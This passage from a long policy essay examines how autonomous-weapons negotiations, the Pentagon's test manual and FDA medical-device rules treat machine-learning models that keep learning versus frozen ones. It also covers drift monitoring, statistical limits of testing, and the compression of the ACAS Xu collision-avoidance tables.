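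There is little evidence that the Chinese drafters misunderstood machine learning. In 2011, the Chinese military's dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, with no mention of learning. In 2018, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that China's delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania interprets China's position as strategic ambiguity. A state that wants to build autonomous weapons has an interest in a definition that excludes nearly all of them, and this explains the learning requirement at least as well as a misunderstanding of machine learning does.

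China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five characteristics but now uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and China proposed a ban on weapons that have all five. "Acceptable" weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. A gun that does not learn after it is fielded and has no off switch fits neither category. It is also unclear whose expectations a weapon must exceed to count as evolving, so whether it counts could depend on what its makers had predicted. China did ask for more specific criteria on this point.

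### A rule for weapons that do not exist yet

Chinese delegates answer the charge of narrowness by arguing, in interviews reported in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. One can make a similar case for the learning requirement, since NASA's adaptive controller learned in flight some two decades ago and more such systems may follow. Treaties take years to negotiate, so diplomats who wait for the weapon to appear may act too late. China's 2022 paper cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. States agreed to that ban before such lasers were in widespread use.

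All this is a good reason for a definition to cover weapons that learn, but not for it to cover only those weapons. A definition can include future learning weapons without making learning a condition, and negotiators can add a special rule for them. The consensus rule is a better argument for China's version, because the major powers might agree to ban a weapon that none of them has, although such a ban would have little effect on the weapons they do have.

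### From learning to effects

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon can become unpredictable because it keeps learning in the field, but also because a model that no longer learns receives unfamiliar inputs. The ICRC's test covers both cases, so nobody has to establish whether a weapon learns before applying it.

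The negotiators moved in the same direction. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the group had provisionally agreed on by 18 December 2025, describes LAWS as weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description doesn't mention learning, so the frozen gun qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons likewise relies on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication. The *Rolling text* also prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require.

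The draft mentions learning only once, where it says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This wording correctly names learning as one way the parameters might change, without assuming that weapons learn.

The problem is that a weapon can learn without changing its mission parameters. The draft does not define "mission parameters", but a nearby clause lists limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A weapon that keeps learning in the field could stay within all of these limits. For example, the gun's orders might still be to attack drones within two kilometres until dawn, even though the weights that determine what it treats as a drone have changed.

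In 2026 the group based the definition on capability. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded shortly before the group adopted its report that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore couldn't exempt the gun by marketing it as an aid for human gunners if it can also fire by itself. At the same session, Turkey said for the record that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. On that reading, a gun that relearns what a drone looks like might well be permitted. Turkey did not mention machine learning, so its statement doesn't show whether the phrase from December was still in the draft.

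The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. At the end of 2026, the convention had no binding rule on autonomous weapons, whether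 or not they learn.

### What a legal reviewer can certify

For now, much depends on states' own reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The December draft recommended such reviews to all states. By September the paragraph on reviews apparently said "must", judging by an objection from Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, that this wording could bind each state only as far as its existing obligations went.

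Like a safety assessor, a legal reviewer relies on evidence about a particular system. Suppose the gun uses the last set of weights from the airfield example, −0.9 for the constant, 0.6 for speed and −0.8 for flutter. The reviewer has it tested on a civilian paraglider with speed 1 and flutter 0. The sum is −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3, so the output is "bird" and the gun does not fire. The reviewer approves the gun for use in certain places and conditions. If the weights are frozen, the same inputs will still produce "bird" in service.

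Now suppose the gun keeps learning after it is fielded. It fails to fire at object B, the drone with speed 2 and flutter 1, and an operator supplies the correct label. The training rule changes the weights to −0.7, 1.0 and −0.6, and the gun would now fire at the drone. But the paraglider's sum has become −0.7 + 1.0 = 0.3, so the gun will also fire at it. The operator's label was right and the software applied the formula correctly. A lawyer could argue that a human intervened by supplying the label, although the operator had no idea that this would endanger paragliders.

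| Weapon | What a review can certify | When the state must look again |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The tested weights, under stated conditions of use | When the conditions of use change |
| Retrained | One released version | At each new release |
| Learning online | The learning rule and every set of weights it is allowed to reach | When learning could go beyond the approved limits |

For retrained weapons, the GGE on LAWS proposed a review of any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Some threshold is sensible, as it is for updates to aircraft systems, but nobody can tell from the size of a change in the weights whether its impact is significant. A single training step was enough to endanger the paraglider. The state therefore has to test each new version before it can decide whether that version needs legal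 review.

For an online learner, as for the roll controller, a reviewer may be able to approve limits instead. The paraglider's sum is the constant's weight plus the speed weight, so the gun won't fire at it as long as that total stays below zero. Engineers could program the gun to reject any update that breaks this limit. It would then have rejected the update in the example and gone on missing object B until it found a correction that fixed the miss and kept the total below zero. But this limit protects only paragliders with this exact reading, and engineers would struggle to write an equivalent for "a civilian" in a deep network that processes camera images. Without a convincing limit, the reviewer has no basis for approving the versions of the weapon that later updates may produce.

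### The Pentagon's test manual

The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101) sets out how military testers should evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024. The department planned to update it, so its current status is worth checking on the Pentagon's Directives Division website. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

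Much of the manual describes machine learning accurately. It explains, for example, that AI-enabled systems "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data". It also distinguishes four sets of data. Developers fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to adjust settings such as the learning rate. They share a third set with the testers to measure the model's abilities "when intended learning is complete". The testers keep the fourth set, the independent test data, to themselves. This set must share no examples with the other three and must include examples unlike the training data.

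Testers use an independent set of examples because developers who can see the test examples may, even unintentionally, adjust the model to do well on those in particular. Its score would then be a poor guide to its performance on new examples. This method also assumes that the model stops learning at some point, so that testers can measure a finished version.

A later clause appears to rest on the opposite assumption, since it requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour and negative test results as the system "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data it operates within". The scope section makes a similar slip by listing machine learning and neural networks alongside "other forms of adaptive algorithms", as if every neural network kept adapting.

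If testers take the clause literally, they have nothing to describe for a gun whose weights are frozen. They could compare checksums of the weights before and after a trial, find them identical and report that the gun had learned nothing. The greater danger is that testers believe the clause. If the gun starts to fire at more birds in October, they may conclude that it has learned bad habits and recommend a return to its spring weights, which would change nothing because it still has them. The gun is behaving differently because the birds have changed, and the remedy is new training data or tighter limits on when the army may use the gun.

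The same confusion affects the analysis of enemy action. The manual lists data poisoning among the operating conditions for testers to consider, and its glossary defines this as manipulation of training, validation or testing data. An enemy in the field can poison a gun that learns online, for instance by using decoys that lead operators to supply wrong labels. The enemy cannot do this to a gun with frozen weights unless engineers later retrain it on battlefield recordings, but can still try evasion, which means finding inputs that the existing weights get wrong.

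The manual is too weak for a weapon that does learn online. Its list of what testing of the complete system "must include" has a clause on learning, so testers have to describe learning even in frozen systems, where none happens. Separate tests of the learning algorithm would show how far the weights could move and in response to what, but the manual lists them only among the things that testing "may include". Testers of a learning system may therefore skip the most informative evidence.

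It is less clear that a mistaken picture produced the clause. Elsewhere the manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often models are trained, including whether they are trained during test events. Whoever wrote that requirement knew that training need not continue in service. The drafters may have wanted one sentence to cover both systems that keep learning and systems that do not, or they may have used "learns" loosely to describe a series of retrained versions.

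Most of the testing in the clause would also be useful for a gun whose model is frozen. The glossary defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that arises when components interact, and negative tests feed a system invalid inputs to see how it responds. A better-informed drafter would have kept the tests for both. The manual also requires timely detection of data drift, which would give the army some warning about the October birds. The FAA's roadmap barely covers drift detection.

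The department could correct the clause by linking it to the question about when training takes place. Testers would look for emergent behaviour in every system, but they would study learning in service only if the test plan showed that the weights could change. Tests of the learning algorithm should be compulsory in those cases.

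## Locked and adaptive algorithms in medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and each review covers one version. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must generally apply again. This suits a catheter, whose design may stay the same for years, better than a learned model, which engineers could retrain every month. Each retraining might need its own application.

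### The 2019 discussion paper

In April 2019 the FDA asked for comments on a possible solution in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that reads X-rays. It was neither a rule nor a draft rule, and the agency warned that it might need new powers from Congress to carry out the idea fully.

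The FDA's paper distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and "does not change with use". The FDA's examples are static lookup tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. These are all fixed functions, but testers can't necessarily check a classifier the way they check a table. The frozen airfield classifier is locked in this sense. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce different outputs before and after a change.

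The agency wrote that the products it had cleared or approved so far had "typically" contained only algorithms that their makers locked before marketing.

The FDA describes adaptation as having two stages, learning and updating. In the learning stage, the algorithm "learns" how to change its behaviour, for example from new cases added to the training database. The update happens when the manufacturer deploys the new version, and until then patients still get results from the old one.

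### Self-changing software or ordinary retraining?

Some of the paper's wording suggests software that changes by itself. The FDA called the ability to learn from real-world use one of the greatest benefits of software based on AI and machine learning, which it described as "highly iterative, autonomous, and adaptive". It also wrote that learning, adaptation and optimisation "are inherent to" such software. This is not literally true, since the agency has cleared a series of locked products.

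The procedures in the paper describe ordinary retraining. In one hypothetical example, a smartphone app helps dermatologists assess skin lesions. The manufacturer collects images from the app's users and trains a new version on them, which the FDA calls the "actively 'learning' (but not distributed)" app. The manufacturer then tests this version, updates the labelling, tells users about the improvement and releases it. The paper's other two hypothetical products, an alarm for intensive care and a program that checks feeding tubes on X-rays, change in the same way. The weights do not change between one patient and the next in any of the examples.

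The paper does allow for a "possibly fully automated process" of making and validating changes. Software could retrain a model each night, test it on a reserved set of cases and install it only if it passed. This differs from online learning, in which the new weights apply to the next patient before any person or program has tested them.

The FDA's introductory remarks therefore reflect a different picture of machine learning from its procedures. Some later writers have adopted the picture from the introduction, and their descriptions don't fit a locked model. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 paper on the policy that followed, contrasts conventional software with AI models that "evolve as they are exposed to new data". An article by lawyers in the National Law Review refers to the technology's "ongoing self-modifications".

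### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in their original application, in a "predetermined change control plan". If the agency accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes later without applying again. The 2019 version had two parts: a list of what might change and a protocol for making the changes safely.

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section (21 U.S.C. *§ 360e–4*), a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", so a manufacturer cannot sell a poor product by promising to improve it. The agency may also require the manufacturer to notify it or others if the device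 does not work as intended under the plan.

Another clause concerns 510(k), the most common route to market, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The manufacturer must compare its device with the earlier one as the FDA originally authorised it, without the changes made under the earlier device's plan. Otherwise, a series of changes that the FDA had never reviewed individually could become the standard for another company's product.

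Section 515C doesn't depend on any picture of machine learning. In the FDA's January 2025 webinar *Final Guidance*, the agency's Jessica Paulsen pointed out that the section applies to all types of device, with or without software, and stressed that plans are optional.

The detailed advice for AI came in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency finalised that December. It recommends three parts:

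1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every device will receive the same update.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
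3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, even if the product has improved. In one of the FDA's examples, engineers retrain an intensive care alarm to make it more sensitive. The new model is no more sensitive than the old one, but it can predict a crisis before it begins. They cannot advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another, a manufacturer makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but it also needs a new application because it has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol.

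The guidance covers automatic changes as well as manual ones, and it equates automatic changes with "continuous learning". This puts two quite different arrangements under one name:

| What happens to the weights | Term in 2019 | Term in 2024 | Tests before new weights affect patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never change | Locked | No plan needed | There are no new weights to test |
| Engineers retrain the model and release a new version | Locked, with manual updates | Manual modification | Engineers test each version |
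| Software retrains the model, tests it and installs it | Adaptive | Automatic modification, "continuous learning" | Software tests each version |
| They change after each case | Adaptive | Automatic modification, "continuous learning" | None, unless a test interrupts the learning |

The word "locked" also came to be used more loosely. The 2024 guidance describes a device updated once a year or less as "primarily 'locked'". This defines locking by how often the manufacturer releases a version, although a device with annual updates is fully locked between them.

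In *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the law firm King & Spalding doubted that the FDA's guidance really accommodates devices that learn while in use. It noted that manufacturers must still verify and validate the entire device for each modification. It also compared the FDA's definition of continuous learning with the one in an international standard. The standard defines it as incremental training while the system operates, and the FDA adds that manufacturers typically validate the changes through a well-defined process. The firm thought this burden could make continuous learning impractical.

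King & Spalding is probably right about the effect, but there is good reason for the burden. In the airfield example, a single correct label for a gull made the classifier miss a drone, and a diagnostic model could fail in the same way. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates, much as engineers could limit the gain of an adaptive flight controller. Without such limits, the only general safeguard is to test each new set of weights before using it, which turns online learning into automated retraining.

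The FDA issued a new edition of the guidance under the same title in August 2025. It kept the three parts.

### A lung-scan model and its second version

The Fibresolve program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Its developers describe the first update under the plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026).

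Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If these details are missing, the program falls back on version 1.

The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases.

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
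|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of IPF patients identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity: share of other patients correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to be "non-inferior", with a margin of ten percentage points. A small difference between two versions can be due to chance, so the developers drew 3,000 random resamples of the patients and recalculated the difference each time to get the intervals in the table. The lower ends, −1.2 and −0.5, are well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both intervals include zero, however, so the trial does not establish that version 2 is better.

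The margin is quite generous. If version 2 had identified three fewer IPF patients than version 1 instead of three more, the interval would have been −9.1 to +1.2, and version 2 would still have passed this part of the test. A plan therefore also needs absolute minimums, such as Fibresolve's requirement that sensitivity exceed 30% and specificity 80%. Each new version should also be compared with the original, as it was here, because small losses could add up over several updates if each version only had to come close to the one before.

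The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. So even this successful update made the result worse for two patients, which is why the whole device needs testing again after a change.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues trained the new network on the same group of patients they had used for version 1, so nothing in this update came from learning in service. The FDA introduced its 2019 proposal by praising software that learns from real-world experience, but here the resulting mechanism was used for an ordinary redesign, and it worked well.

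The test patients came from registries and clinical trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison fair, since any difference in results must come from the software. But the comparison cannot show how well either version performs on patients and scanners in 2026.

### How many devices change

The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 devices with AI by 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The agency's list contained 1,247 when it was retrieved in December 2025 for *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), and 956 of those were for radiology.

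*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found change control plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. More than half of these 28 were radiology devices.

*Regulating AI Adaptation*, a 2024 analysis of updates to FDA-authorised devices, found that manufacturers had reported updates by retraining for under 2% of devices. This figure may miss updates that manufacturers did not disclose. It is compatible with the 16.7% figure because that figure covers only devices from 2024, and a manufacturer with a plan need never use it.

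Nobody appears to have published a count of authorised devices that learn in service. The retraining figure may miss some of them, since a manufacturer might not report online learning as retraining. But the FDA's 2019 remark and the scarcity of reported updates suggest that such devices are rare. For most of the 1,247 devices, a model that stays the same for years is probably the more pressing problem.

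### Two early objections

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a society of health data specialists, replied to the FDA in June 2019. AMIA (2019) supported the proposal but objected that it treated locked and continuously learning software too much alike. Under its protocol, the FDA expected manufacturers to retrain their products periodically, in controlled conditions, with time to test the result. But AMIA's members reported that many products were meant to adapt constantly to data arriving in near real time.

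AMIA asked for periodic evaluation, perhaps after a set amount of data or a set time such as a year, whether or not a manufacturer planned any updates. For software that changes gradually, it wanted a comparison with a fixed historical version and an FDA review once the difference exceeded some limit. It also worried that attackers could feed a learning system false data, and that hospitals had no practical way of knowing whether a product suited their patients. To help hospitals, it suggested building a description of the training population into the software, which could then estimate how well it applied to an unusual patient.

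The letter's own example shows how easily people confuse changes to an algorithm with changes to the data it searches. A diagnostic program takes in new medical literature and hospital records every day. A doctor in New Mexico consults it about a patient who has the symptoms of lupus but negative tests. The program finds similar patients, two of whom turned out to have Lyme disease. Lyme disease doesn't spread in New Mexico, so the program suggests asking about travel, and the patient turns out to have caught it elsewhere. According to AMIA, the program had updated its own algorithms. But a frozen program searching a growing database could have done all this, because new records can change the results without changing the algorithm. In the example, the manufacturer then revalidates the algorithm before marketing the modified version, which is the kind of controlled update that AMIA had said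 was unrealistic.

AMIA may thus have overestimated how many products learned in service. Its request for evaluation "irrespective of planned updates" was still right, and it matters most for locked devices. The evaluation would have to use recent patients, because a locked model will always give the same results on stored cases as it did before.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science* in December 2019. They asked whether regulators should authorise only the version of an algorithm they had reviewed or let it adapt. They argued that regulators should focus less on plans for future changes to the algorithm and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment. In an earlier version of the abstract, they wrote that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, and the FDA's approach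 to it, "miss the central risks".

They named three such risks: concept drift, covariate shift (which AEPD calls data drift) and instability, which can lead a model to treat similar patients differently. All three can affect a locked model. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes the team's warning that unrecognised updates "or new types of data can cause large and costly mistakes".

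Change control plans are still useful, although the argument about drift is convincing. If monitoring shows that a model has become worse at detecting tumours, a manufacturer without a plan may need to file a new application before it can release a repaired version. Until then, the hospital must choose between a faulty program and none. A plan can shorten that wait. Under a plan, the manufacturer also tests the new version before any patient depends on it, which catches some errors that monitoring would find too late.

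### A locked model in a changing hospital

The FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. A new patient's scan is never exactly the same as an old one, so this guarantee covers few of the cases that matter to a doctor. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists several reasons why new scans may differ from those that developers used: a different scanner or settings, different image reconstruction software, a different population, or a disease that appears in a new way. Any of these changes can cause errors. The paper also warns that a model's performance on new data deteriorates over time until doctors can no longer rely on it, which is too sweeping as a prediction about every model.

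Fibresolve gives an idea of the size of the effect. Version 2 identified 57.5% of IPF patients on the thin-slice scans its developers intend it for, but 44.6% across all 300 patients, including those with thicker or less suitable scans. Among patients who still had more than 75% of their expected lung capacity, each version identified only 11.8%. This group is small, so the figure is imprecise, but the developers also describe milder or earlier disease as the hardest to detect.

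Suppose a hospital begins to refer patients earlier, while their lungs still work well. This would be good medical practice, but it would also give the program more of the patients it is worst at diagnosing. The program's overall sensitivity could fall sharply even though it is still locked.

Even if the program detects the disease equally well in every patient, its alarms can become less useful when fewer patients have the disease. A hypothetical program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is first used in a specialist clinic, where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. It flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 others, so half of its alarms are correct. The hospital then uses it for general screening, where 20 in 1,000 have the disease. It flags 18 of these and 98 of the 980 others. Fewer than one in six alarms is now correct, and doctors may begin to ignore the alarms.

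One of the four principles in the FDA's 2019 paper was that manufacturers should track how their products perform in use. But the agency attached this principle to a voluntary framework for products that change. It expected manufacturers to report the updates made under their plans, along with performance figures, and suggested basing the frequency of reports partly on the number and types of modifications. A manufacturer that never intended to modify its model had no reason to enter the framework, even though the hospital using that model might change just as much.

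The law explains this emphasis better than a mistaken belief that medical AI usually rewrites itself would. A manufacturer must return to the FDA when it significantly changes a device, and the agency was looking for a way to make that duty less burdensome. The manufacturer has no such duty when a hospital installs new scanners. The FDA had also stated, correctly, that most of the products it had authorised were locked. Its general remarks about learning may have made the gap harder to notice, but there is no good evidence that they created it.

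The change control plan would make sense even to someone who understood machine learning perfectly, because retrained models need testing and repeated regulatory applications cause delay. But the rules lacked an equally clear procedure for a model that stays the same.

### The turn to performance monitoring

Regulators were aware of the problem. In Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?*, Marc Lamoureux, manager of Health Canada's digital health division, said "Drift happens" and added that good performance today did not necessarily mean good performance tomorrow.

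In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers many questions about monitoring, including how they will notice declining performance in particular groups of patients, whether drift will trigger retraining and whether they can return to an earlier version. It also asks whether they have a plan to monitor performance in use beyond the controls that apply to devices generally and, if not, why they don't need one. These are good questions for any device that uses machine learning, but they appear in advice on writing an optional plan for changes.

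According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, on 30 September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical experience and recommendations on measuring and evaluating how AI-enabled devices perform in the real world. The request covered AI-enabled devices in general, including locked models whose manufacturers had no plan to update them. This was close to what Babic and colleagues had recommended almost six years earlier, although a request for comments does not require anyone to monitor devices.

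Monitoring is difficult, which helps explain why the FDA was still asking how to do it. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients a month with a certain disease, and a locked model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The expected number of missed patients rises from two a month to four. But a model that still has 90% sensitivity will miss four or more in about 13% of months by chance, so one such month is weak evidence that its sensitivity has fallen. Over a year, the expected number of misses rises from 24 to 48, a difference that would almost never arise by chance, but by then the model has missed about 24 additional patients.

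The hospital must also learn which patients really had the disease. For IPF, this can require a surgical biopsy or long follow-up, and doctors may not investigate patients whom the program has wrongly cleared. Checking the inputs is quicker because it requires no diagnoses. Software can compare patients' ages, the type of scanner or the brightness of the images with the training data and warn when they differ. These checks cannot detect concept drift, however, because the scans may look the same after doctors change the definition of the disease.

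Pooling results from many hospitals would reveal a general decline sooner, but it could hide a problem at one hospital with a new scanner. Manufacturers therefore need both pooled and local results.

The FDA took up monitoring again in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, including some on monitoring after a product goes on sale. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper grades risk by how strongly the software directs a user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Both criteria apply equally to locked and adaptive models.

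The FDA also raised the possibility that software might supervise other software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the agency asked how to evaluate such a supervisor. This is difficult because a supervisor that is itself a learned model may make the same mistakes as the device or become unreliable when the patients change. A falling score could then mean that either the device or the supervisor has got worse, and doctors would still have to check a sample of cases independently to find out which.

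Neither the 2025 request nor the 2026 paper is binding. A rule based on them should apply to locked devices as well as to those with change control plans. It should require the manufacturer to state which patients, scanners and clinical uses its evidence covers, and to arrange checks of the device on recent patients at fixed intervals. Events such as a new scanner, a new group of patients or a new definition of the disease should also trigger a check. A hospital that replaced its CT scanner would then test the locked model on new scans with known diagnoses before relying on it again, even though the software had not changed.

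## Treating a trained model as a lookup table

A lookup table holds a stored answer for every input it covers. A program finds the row that matches the input and returns the answer in that row, much as a sailor reads the time of high water from a tide table. A frozen model resembles a table in that the same input always gives the same output. But an inspector can print a table and compare every row with the right answer. A frozen model has weights instead of rows, and it computes an answer only when someone supplies an input.

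The difference between a trained model and a lookup table may not matter when the model has few possible inputs. If the airfield's radar reported speed and flutter with 100 possible values each, the frozen classifier could receive only 10,000 different inputs. Engineers could run it on all of them in less than a second and give the inspector a complete table of inputs and outputs.

Nobody could check a model's output for every possible image. A picture in MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. A billion computers each checking a trillion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^39. Nearly all the possible pictures look like static, so their labels hardly matter, but nobody could list the rest either. A hospital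 scan has even more possible versions, because it has far more pixels and each can take many shades of grey.

The FDA classed both static lookup tables and complex classifiers as locked algorithms. This grouping is sound for judging whether a product changes after review, which was the agency's question, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide how to test a product. There is no sign that the agency did so, since the same paper makes the rigour of an evaluation depend on the test methods and on the quality and relevance of the test data, which would matter much less if testers could check every entry, as in a lookup table.

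### How much a clean test record proves

Engineers who cannot check every input have to test a sample. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it will receive. The chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, engineers by convention reject any p that would give that result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a thousand tests without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. One failure in the thousand raises that bound to about 0.47%.

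The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, error-free results on winter recordings would not be evidence of how the model performs on the airfield's gulls in October.

To claim that its program misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000, a manufacturer needs to test it on 3,000 patients with cancer and find no misses. Healthy patients don't count, so if one person in 200 at a screening clinic has the disease, the trial must include about 600,000 people. Real trials are much smaller. Even a perfect score on the 83 IPF patients in the Fibresolve trial would be compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 3.5%.

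Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing would require 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for about 340 years without such a failure. If engineers retrained the model during the test, they would have to start again. Simulation is faster, but it would support the figure only for simulated flights.

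The authorities do not ask for such evidence about ordinary software. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by specialists from aircraft manufacturers, NASA and the FAA, explains that safety assessments do not quantify software reliability. They rely on a disciplined development process. Requirements tracing supports that process but works less well for learned models, and AVSI considers it practically infeasible to make up the lost confidence by testing alone.

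### Collision avoidance by table

One aviation system really was a lookup table. ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and costs. A computer then calculated in advance the expected cost of every advisory in every situation.

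The results fill five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a row for every combination of ten values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft, which makes 89,799,840 rows per table. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest row and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

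A computer can check all these rows, and an engineer can correct a wrong one without affecting the others. The airfield classifier's answers all depend on the same three weights, so correcting one can change others.

Each table takes up 944 MB, and the whole set is too large for current avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing a table of more than 2 GB, in an early version of the system, with 45 small neural networks that approximated it and together needed less than 3 MB. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. They could sometimes do better, since a network gives a separate answer for situations that fall between two rows of the table.

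### What the compression lost

Average performance can hide where the errors are. Boniol and colleagues checked one network per table against that table's rows. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of rows where the answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of rows where the answer was a turn. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a weak left turn may be enough where the table's answer is a strong one. Some disagreements may also arise because the networks date from an early prototype and the tables may be a different version.

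One remedy is to keep part of the table alongside the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tried this at the German Aerospace Center on two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X. They ran a network on every row of the table, collected the rows it got wrong and stored the correct answers in a small table. The system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The best networks got at least 97% of the rows right, and the combination got all of them right. This guarantee covers only the grid points in the original table, so it holds in flight only if the system rounds each measurement to the grid before the network receives it.

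Boniol and colleagues used a binary decision diagram instead of a network. It is like a flow chart that merges branches leading to the same set of answers. The diagram reproduces the advisory in every row but leaves out the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft approach at once.

| Form of one ACAS Xu table | Size | Agreement with the original advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Exact |
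| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 57–70% of rows that call for a turn |
| Networks with a table of their errors | At least 65 MB | Exact on the grid |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | Exact on the grid, without the costs |

The argument for using a network was that the table would not fit, but an exact method has now largely removed that reason for encounters with a single intruder. Both that method and listing a network's errors require a table with the right answer in every row, and nobody has such a table for lung scans.

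### What formal proof recovered

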